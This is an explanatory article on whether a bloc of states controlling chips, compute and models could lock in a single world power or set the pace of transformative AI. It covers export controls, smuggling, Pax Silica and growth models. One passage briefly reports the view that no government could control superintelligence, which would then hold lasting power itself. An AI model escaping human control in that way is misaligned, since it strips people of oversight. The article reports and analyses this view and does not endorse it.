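# Could a bloc of states that controls advanced AI lock in a single world power and set the pace of transformative AI?

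## The question and the ideas behind it

China and the United States lead the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Some writers on AI and international politics think that a state, or a group of states acting together, could use this concentration of AI development and chip production to gain lasting dominance over all others. A related idea is that such a group could decide how soon the most powerful AI arrives and how fast the world has to adapt to it.

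### Kinds of AI and what they run on

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016, in *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, to explain the priorities of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Most readers thought he meant a smaller change, so his colleague Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. The Industrial Revolution changed these measures far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did, and far more than people usually imagine when they speak of a "fourth industrial revolution". The definition concerns effects, so an AI could be transformative while lacking many human abilities.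 For example, a system that could only do laboratory research might qualify if it did it very well and ran in millions of copies.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do it. A firm could give such a system any desk job, from bookkeeping to chip design. Definitions differ in how capable the system must be. Rendall and his co-authors compare AGI with the most competent humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes measuring them with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. This difference probably explains some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive. A few researchers maintain that it already has, while many others expect it within a decade.

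Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. Rendall and colleagues suggest it may be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or field mice. One example would be an AI that did in a week what would take the world's scientists ten years. Superintelligence could come from an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and the improved AI speeds it up further. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

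As of December 2026, AI models can work alone on long technical tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates them, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. AI agents already do a crucial part of AI engineering, which Rendall and his co-authors say is arguably the early stage of an intelligence explosion. No economy has yet changed on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so transformative AI has not yet arrived.

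Advanced AI depends on compute, the computing power used to train and operate it, which in practice means advanced chips and the data centres that house them. Engineers measure the compute used to train a model in arithmetic operations. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of a scientific review. A run of that size would take about 3,200 years on one chip performing 10^15 operations a second, or about four months on ten thousand such chips. A government that can withhold chips in those quantities therefore has some say over who trains the largest models.

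A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. California's Senate Bill 53 defines it as a general-purpose foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed threshold because the boundary moves as the technology improves. The moving boundary is more useful for understanding rivalry between states, because the leader keeps advancing while other countries work to reach its present level. If a country needs a year to reach that level, the leader has a lead time of one year.

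A bloc is a group of states that coordinates its policy on AI inputs or models, with or without a formal alliance. The United States and the allies that join it in restricting AI chip exports are the obvious example. A Chinese-led trading group that shared its best models only among its members would be another.

### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) gave the name "singleton" to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It also has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

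This definition does not specify how the agency rules. A world dictatorship would be a singleton, and so would a democratic world republic whose people pursue quite different goals. A singleton need not be a state. Bostrom's examples include a friendly superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise stays out of sight, and a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people followed such a code and could detect cheats, everyone else would have reason to join, and world society might act as one agent without a single government. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Every singleton would be able to solve global coordination problems, such as halting an arms race that no participant dares to quit alone.

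A bloc would be a singleton if its members had permanently merged their decision-making and no rival could threaten them, even if no member had subdued the others. It would not be a singleton if its members kept separate governments that could quarrel and leave, however far ahead of the rest of the world it was.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes one way a singleton could arise, through a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has this when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a 2025 essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI). *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that a technology able to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that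 dominating the world may require much more than destroying it. For example, two nuclear-armed states can each destroy the other but may be unable to rule it.

Katja Grace (2014), summarizing a chapter of the book in *Superintelligence 7*, distinguishes having a decisive advantage from using it to build a singleton. Readers who commented on her summary argued about the United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. One thought it could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities and building more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. A third added that a government offered even odds of hegemony and destruction would probably decline the bet. If the United States did hold a decisive advantage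 in those years, it let the advantage lapse. That would count against the online essay *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, which finds it implausible that several groups could hold such an advantage in turn without using it to entrench themselves.

Grace's summary lists three things that widen the gap between a leader and its competitors: a faster takeoff (the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence), slow diffusion of ideas to competitors, and AI that solves the leader's problem of keeping its own people loyal. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who contributed a dissenting passage to the same post, doubts that the gap usually gets wide enough for the leader to outcompete the rest of the world. He argues that new technologies tend to spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity.

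Christiano's argument is strong when applied to a company but much weaker when applied to a bloc of states. By Forethought's estimate, the United States and its allies already account for more than half of world output, so they would not need such a jump. Christiano also acknowledges that in wartime a technology may stay within one country or coalition.

In a unipolar outcome, one centre of power has a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control what happens next. In a multipolar outcome, several centres can still check one another. Either is possible with very capable AI. Grace observes that if copies of the same powerful system work for many rival owners, AI as a whole may outperform humanity while no single owner dominates.

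### The chain of claims

The proposition that a bloc could lock in a single world power is a series of claims, each of which takes the previous one for granted:

1. A bloc controls the inputs to advanced AI.
2. Control of the inputs gives the bloc a lead in AI.
3. The lead becomes economic or military dominance.
4. Dominance narrows from the bloc to one power.
5. That power lasts.

A bloc that controls the inputs to AI, such as chips, might hasten or delay transformative AI without ever dominating anyone.

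*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought, the dominance doctrine, that links most of the steps in this chain. Its adherents expect AI to take over most of the work of AI research, after which any lead, however small, can only grow. In their view, the leader then applies its AI to weapons and defences until it can neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself, and makes its position permanent by forcing all other AI programmes to stop. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner hope for a version in which a coalition of democracies holds the lead.

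Other experts dispute different steps in this argument. Believers in what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without producing any military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others. Believers in the extinction doctrine largely accept the forecast of runaway progress, but they doubt that any government could control superintelligence. If none could, the superintelligence itself would hold the lasting power. Amadori and colleagues add that even under the dominance doctrine's own assumptions, it is unclear whether a state that won the race could remain internally stable.

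A chain of claims like this can be improbable even when each claim looks likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five claims has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. At 60 per cent each, it falls to about 8 per cent. If a follower learns to make its own chips or steals the leader's models, that is enough to stop the sequence before one power dominates the others.

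There are errors to avoid in the other direction too. A lead could become dominance through the economy or through weapons, and a rival that blocks one route has not blocked the other. The links also share causes, so they should not be estimated independently. An intelligence explosion, for example, would tend to widen the leader's economic and military margins together. A broken link would defeat this argument for a single world power, but one could still emerge by another path, for instance if one country outgrew the rest of the world with no bloc behind it.

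The claim that dominance would become permanent deserves particular suspicion, because many states have been dominant but none has become a single world power. Forethought reports that Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Other countries then adopted the new technologies, and in the twentieth century Japan and China grew much faster than the leading economies by using what others had already discovered. Britain had hegemony, a lead that rivals could erode over time. Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as one power's rule, becomes extremely hard to reverse for a very long time, as it would if a government's surveillance caught every conspiracy for a thousand years.

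A single power ruling the whole world might last longer than past hegemonies did. A badly run state may lose ground to competitors or lose people to emigration, and its citizens can see better-run societies abroad. Bostrom points out that a singleton would not face these pressures, because it has no rivals outside it. Internal challengers could still emerge, but he thought a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could prevent this. His claim depends on technologies that did not exist when he wrote.

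### Two senses of timing

Setting the pace of transformative AI could mean changing when it arrives, which forecasters call timelines, or how fast the transition goes once it has begun, which they call takeoff. If AGI arrives in 2030, for example, superintelligence might follow within a year or take fifteen. The arrival date is the same in both cases, but governments and armies have fifteen years to adjust in the slower one.

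Policy proposals often affect both when AGI arrives and how long the passage from AGI to superintelligence takes. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). The plan would lengthen the passage if AGI still arrived in 2030, and would postpone its start if the same measures also delayed AGI.

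Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes a similar cut with two variables. He writes the time until launch as

$$T = T_{\text{agi}} + T_{\text{pause}},$$

where $T_{\text{agi}}$ is the time until AGI first becomes technically deployable and $T_{\text{pause}}$ is any further delay that people choose before deploying it at scale. He thinks $T_{\text{agi}}$ may be the harder of the two to change by much, since it depends largely on how difficult the technical problem is and on investment that intense competition drives. The pause may be more a matter of deliberate choice by company leaders or policymakers. In his model, which weighs the interests of people now alive, many settings favour reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly, because researchers can make rapid progress on safety once they have the actual system to study.

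A deliberate pause could slow the transition to transformative AI, but so could construction, regulation and reluctance. Pausing also uses up a leader's advantage unless its rivals pause too. If they continue, the leader can pause only for as long as its lead time before they catch up.

The speed of AI progress also matters to the contest for dominance, because the same lead in time gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. Suppose the follower is $L$ months behind the leader, and both double some measure of capability every $D$ months. The leader's systems are then $2^{L/D}$ times as capable as the follower's by that measure. A six-month lead makes them about 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

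## How a group of states can control chips, computing power and models

A bloc can interrupt the development of advanced AI at several points, from the machines that print chips to the online services that rent chips out. No country holds all of these points. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 positions, and find that the positions a country's firms hold often differ from those located on its territory. Swiss companies, for example, have links to nine positions, while operations in Switzerland account for one. The report adds that neither kind of link is enough to give a government control, which also requires a law that can stop a shipment and a company that would obey it.

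American law has the longest reach because, under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with certain American software, technology or equipment. Shipping a chip from a Taiwanese factory to a customer in Malaysia can therefore require a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants or refuses these licences. Since October 2022 it has used them to keep the most advanced AI chips, and the tools for making them, out of China.

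### From lithography to finished chips

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, so the Dutch government decides who gets them through export licences. The United States coordinated its 2022 export controls with the Netherlands and Japan, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026). Chinese factories work around these controls by using older machines to expose each layer of the chip several times, which is slower and more expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, doubts that China will produce advanced lithography machines before 2030.

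A foundry then uses these machines to make the chips. One Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. China's best foundry, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI chips, has partly avoided this handicap by getting silicon from TSMC. Engineers who took apart its leading chip of 2025 found TSMC parts.

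BIS tried to close that route with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It requires foundries to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless an approved designer ordered it or the foundry can show otherwise. In November 2026 BIS gave foundries fewer ways to show this, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

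Taiwan is also a weak point for the United States, the leader in AI, because a blockade of the island would cut American data centres off from new chips. But Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron dominate its production. BIS added this memory to its controls in December 2024. Epoch AI considers it the tightest limit on Huawei's production in 2026, and Huawei has responded in three ways:

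- It stockpiled Korean memory before the controls took effect.
- It obtained more through smugglers.
- It designed one version of its newest chip around slower Chinese memory, for the stage of running a model that depends least on memory speed.

By Epoch AI's median estimates, Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, and about a third of them will depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even if it also smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply of memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

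The United States leads in chip design. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon designed much of the rest. Huawei's most powerful chip does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together, with 384 in one of its systems compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack.

Analysts compare chipmakers' total output in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same computing power on paper. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Nvidia's output that year alone would exceed the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counted worldwide.

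The comparison on paper probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips, because its software is less mature and leaves more of each chip idle. For tasks limited by memory speed, however, Huawei's best chip may perform as well per dollar as Nvidia's. That could matter more for running finished models than for training new ones.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters and China had 15 per cent. In October 2026 it published an estimate, based on customs records and Chinese production figures, that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The first estimate measures clusters and the second traces chips, so comparing them does not show that China's share fell by a third.

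All other countries together have the remaining 18 per cent. A bloc of the United States and every other country except China could therefore hold at most about 90 per cent. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal calls the AI world bipolar for this reason. He describes the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers that hope to depend less on Washington and Beijing by gaining an advantage in one part of the supply chain.

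Companies own most of this compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All five are American, so the US government can regulate them, but it does not decide what they train.

China's largest sites are also much smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the estimated capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A developer training one very large model needs its chips close together, so the size of the biggest sites matters as well as the national total.

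### American rules since January 2025

In its last days the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, probably the most complete plan for an AI bloc that any government has written. The law firm Perkins Coie described it in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025). It put every country in one of three tiers:

- **Tier 1** consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. Their companies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions.
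- **Tier 2** was everyone else outside the embargoed group, including India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Each country had a quota of roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which it could double by giving Washington certain assurances.
- **Tier 3** was China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS would normally refuse their applications.

The rule also limited where the largest buyers could build. An American company with blanket approval to ship chips abroad had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put the rest in other countries, but no more than 7 per cent in any single Tier 2 country.

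The rule was also the first to restrict model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. BIS required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule also covered foreign models above that threshold if their developers had used chips under American control.

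The rule exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. It also exempted closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open-weight model, because requiring a licence would do little to keep that capability from rivals who could already download a comparable model. The threshold was about twice the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the rule covered no existing model when it appeared.

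Companies never had to comply. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Chip companies and partner governments had protested. According to the Atlantic Council, India, Singapore and the UAE resented a system that would have kept them at least a generation behind the frontier.

Over the next eighteen months, American policy moved in several directions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules on selling certain chips to China. BIS now judged each license application separately instead of presuming that it would refuse. One of the rule's conditions is that a seller may ship no more than half as much of a product to China as it ships to customers in the United States.

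Even sales within such limits could greatly increase China's AI computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more of it than the country could produce at home until 2028 or 2029.

China's chip shortage is now partly its own choice, because Beijing has been reluctant to accept the offer of H200s. About 600,000 of them were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026). China may want to protect Huawei's market or avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

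The UAE, by contrast, went from being distrusted by Washington to being favoured. A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026 placed it in a group of countries with easier access to American technology, though chips still need a licence unless the buyer is on an approved list. The law firm Covington reports that the list includes the UAE government, eight American companies, and the Emirati AI firms G42 and Core42. The approvals for the government and the two Emirati firms expire on 6 April 2027, except for any entity that has become an American company by then. Washington is thus offering a partner's leading firms more chips if they come under American jurisdiction.

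The latest change to American export rules, which took effect on 19 November 2026, limits remote access to computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export. American rules therefore did not stop a data centre in Malaysia from renting a Chinese company the same chips that the company could not buy, as the law firm Wiley explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS (2026) presented the new rule as aligning remote access with the limits on physical shipments.

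Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. The Diffusion Rule equated 790 million units with about 50,000 high-end chips, so 12 million is about 760 chips. Even if each chip constantly performed 10^15 operations a second, they would need more than four years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power to serve customers or run experiments, but far too little at one site to train a frontier model.

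BIS counts data centres together if their operators link them to share work. A Chinese company might still exceed the limit in total by renting just under it from each of many unconnected sites, though that computing power would not be well suited to training one large model. The rule also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

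The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. The United States now has detailed controls on the chips used to train frontier models but no dedicated export control on the models' weights. Keeping the weights from rivals depends largely on the security of the companies that hold them.

### Pax Silica

Partner governments had no vote on any of these rules. The closest thing to a joint institution is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of everything AI needs, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from the American think tank ITIF, lists seven first signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Atlantic Council counts eleven at the launch, but the Hudson Institute's list also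 implies seven, since it has Qatar and the UAE, which joined later, as the eighth and ninth.

India signed the declaration on 20 February 2026, and the European Commission signed it for the EU on 25 June. By August the declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on expanding access to AI.

The Pax Silica declaration is non-binding, according to its entry on Kris Yotam's wiki. Its text, reprinted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, opens by affirming a commitment to shared prosperity, technological progress and economic security. The European Commission says it has committed to working with partners to advance AI and supply chain security. The State Department has said that the partnership is "not about isolating others", The Tribune reported.

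Members get some practical benefits. The United States offers them help with buying American AI products, and at least three members have promised money from their sovereign wealth funds. Bhandari notes in *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026) that the declaration promises trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, but that the details remain unsettled. He thinks Washington should at least assure partners that it will not arbitrarily withdraw technology they have adopted.

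Singapore's experience suggests that he is right to worry. The country was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, and eleven months later the United States put it on the list of five countries whose chip imports need a licence. The UAE got its better terms through an American rule written for it alone. The National (2026) reports that the UAE and the United States have a separate AI partnership alongside Pax Silica. Membership seems to let a country take part in discussions without giving it any say over American licences.

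Pax Silica therefore coordinates supply but does not give its members joint control. That would require at least a licensing policy that members set together, and perhaps shared data centres that no single member could switch off, and Pax Silica has neither. When the Atlantic Council assessed it in 2026, the Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the most important governments in the supply chain, were taking part but had not signed.

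Blocking a rival takes much less cooperation than building AI together. A bloc needs every input to build frontier AI, but it can hold a rival back by withholding just one input that the rival cannot replace, provided that all suppliers of that input refuse to sell. Extreme ultraviolet machines have only one supplier, and the Dutch government can stop its exports. For high-bandwidth memory, two governments would be enough. A handful of states can therefore deny China the best chips without a treaty, but this gives most of them little influence over how the United States uses its own lead.

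### Smuggled and rented chips

Smuggling has been a large source of China's advanced chips. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end smuggled chips would have made up most of China's AI compute.

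The researchers reached this figure in two ways. They added up the diverted shipments in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. They also multiplied the likely number of Chinese dealers by the likely sales of each, which gave 700,000. Some of the same chips appear in both sets of evidence, so the closeness of the two results gives less support to the figure than two independent estimates would. The first method also depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which the researchers put at between 10 and 80 per cent.

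Trade statistics also suggest that chips are being smuggled into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). The mismatch could have other causes, but it is consistent with the criminal cases. Some American policymakers now want ways to check where chips physically are (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*).

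Smuggling on this scale could keep several Chinese developers near the frontier, since 660,000 H100-equivalents is about what the American company xAI had at the time. But it has changed the overall balance little, because it was only about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute.

Rented computing power is much harder to measure. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud providers do not publish how much Chinese customers use and apparently do not tell the US government either. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes rented chips, and its national shares are based on where chips went, so Chinese developers may have had considerably more compute than either figure implies. Enforcing the November rule will depend on suppliers identifying their customers' customers, and a Chinese company that rents through a foreign front company could be hard to spot.

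### China's leverage over minerals

China also controls materials that its rivals need. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, electronics and chip-making equipment. Pax Silica's members still depend on countries outside the group for minerals, and the Atlantic Council doubts that Australia and India could meet that demand alone.

China used this advantage in October 2025, when it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even small amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. This claim over foreign products was much like the one the United States makes over chips. Within weeks the two governments agreed to a truce. China suspended the new controls, and BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended an American rule that had extended trade restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies.

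The threat won relief from one rule, but the ban on selling China the most advanced chips stayed in place. China's advantage in refining minerals may also fade sooner than the bloc's advantage in chipmaking equipment. Only ASML has sold extreme ultraviolet machines, whereas other countries could build new refineries within several years if they accepted the cost and pollution. The Atlantic Council proposes a fund to pay for refineries in mineral-producing countries. Until the new refineries exist, China can still impose economic costs in response to any tightening of the chip rules.

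### How far behind the followers are

A follower can also learn from the leader's models without importing chips or stealing weights. In distillation, a developer sends a rival's model large numbers of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to reproduce them. In early 2025, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this. Companies can close suspicious accounts, but they cannot easily tell a determined copier from a heavy user. The copier still needs chips for its own training, and the method works only on models the leader has made available.

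The gap between models is much smaller than the gap in compute. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. Epoch AI had put the gap between open and closed models at six to seven months in cybersecurity, so the size of the lead depends on the skill.

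The United States has about seven times China's compute, but its public models lead by only a few months. A gap this short would have weakened the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. The rule's exemption threshold rose with the best open-weight model, so many closed models might have escaped the licence requirement within months of release.

The American lead may be larger than public models show, since American companies have stronger unreleased models. Chinese developers can train a model nearly as good as an American one and still lack the chips to run it for as many customers or on as much research. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Lower prices and a smaller home market for paid software probably explain part of that difference, but a company short of chips also has less computing power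 to sell.

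## Whether a leading bloc could outgrow the rest of the world

A lead in chips and models gives a bloc little control over other countries unless it leads to a broader advantage, such as economic weight. In August 2025, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, considered whether the country ahead in AI could outgrow all the others, without attacking anyone, until it produced more than 99 per cent of world output. Davidson calls his answer speculative, and he doesn't consider whether other countries would use force to stop the leading country.

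### How a larger economy could pull away

Economic growth in recent history has been roughly exponential, which means output has risen by about the same percentage every year. Two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. The US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and if both grow by 3 per cent a year, it will still be about eight times as large in 2100.

Growth is superexponential when the growth rate keeps rising. Davidson thinks this could happen after AGI, once robots can do physical work too. Today a country can use its output to build more machines, but not to produce many more workers. With AGI, it could build chips and robots that do people's work, then use their output to build more.

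His simplest model of this is hyperbolic growth:

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

Here $Y_0$ is output at the start, $t$ is the number of years since then, and $k$ measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is $kY$, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose two trading blocs start with outputs of 60 and 40, exchange neither goods nor technology, and both have $k = 1/6000$. The larger initially grows at 1 per cent a year and the smaller at about 0.7 per cent.

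| Year | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives the larger bloc infinite output in year 100, so it cannot describe a real economy once energy or materials run short.

The smaller bloc follows the same path as the larger one, 50 years behind. It reaches 60 in year 50 and would reach 600 in year 140. The delay stays the same, but it produces a larger gap in output as growth speeds up. Davidson uses the same reasoning to estimate how fast growth would have to become for a leader to pull far ahead. A country whose economy is 50 per cent larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 per cent. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, which makes the leader's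 economy 128 times as large as its rival's. He thinks the doubling time could fall to weeks at the limits of technology.

All this assumes that both blocs turn output into growth equally well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that authoritarian countries would expand their industry faster, because they can reinvest more of their output or ignore environmental rules. In the example, if the smaller bloc's $k$ were one and a half times the larger's, the two would grow at the same rate and their shares would stay at 60 and 40. If it were twice as large, the smaller bloc would catch up in year 50. A modest advantage in size is therefore easy to cancel. RAND, an American research organisation, has simulated when a follower can still restore the balance.

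### Whether growth would accelerate that much

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, whose median forecast for American economic growth was 2.5 per cent a year. Even in a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, their median forecast for 2050 was 3.5 per cent. AI experts expected 5.3 per cent in the same scenario, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

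A leading bloc that grew one percentage point a year faster than everyone else would increase its share of world output only slowly. If a bloc with 60 per cent of world output grew by 3.5 per cent a year while everyone else grew by 2.5 per cent, its share would rise to about 66 per cent after 25 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, gives the economists' reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Ageing populations and trade wars would offset some of the gains. Several economists also pointed out that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth.

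In the survey, which closed in February 2026, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance. They might give it more now. But Karger and his co-authors found that experts disagree mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it will exist, so faster AI progress alone would not convince them of Davidson's view.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, offer a more precise reason for doubt. They argue that production has "weak links", tasks that hold back total output however well everything else goes. Their model combines the outputs $Y_i$ of separate tasks as

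$$Y = \left(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, is less than 1. This means that extra output of one task is a poor replacement for another.

With $\sigma = 1/2$ and ten tasks that each have an output of 1, unlimited output in one task would raise the total by only 11 per cent if the other nine stayed the same. Unlimited output in five tasks would double the total, and in nine tasks would raise it tenfold. The total becomes unlimited only when machines do all ten. Most of the gain therefore comes at the end of automation, and an economy can look almost normal until then. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices at great speed while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

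In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth reaches 2.5 per cent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation in American business. If the whole economy instead changes as fast as the computer industry has, output explodes, but not until around 2060.

In other models, growth explodes much sooner. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) identify two feedback loops. Discoveries in one field speed up research in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research elsewhere leads to infinite output within six years. They also find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if machines take over tasks fast enough.

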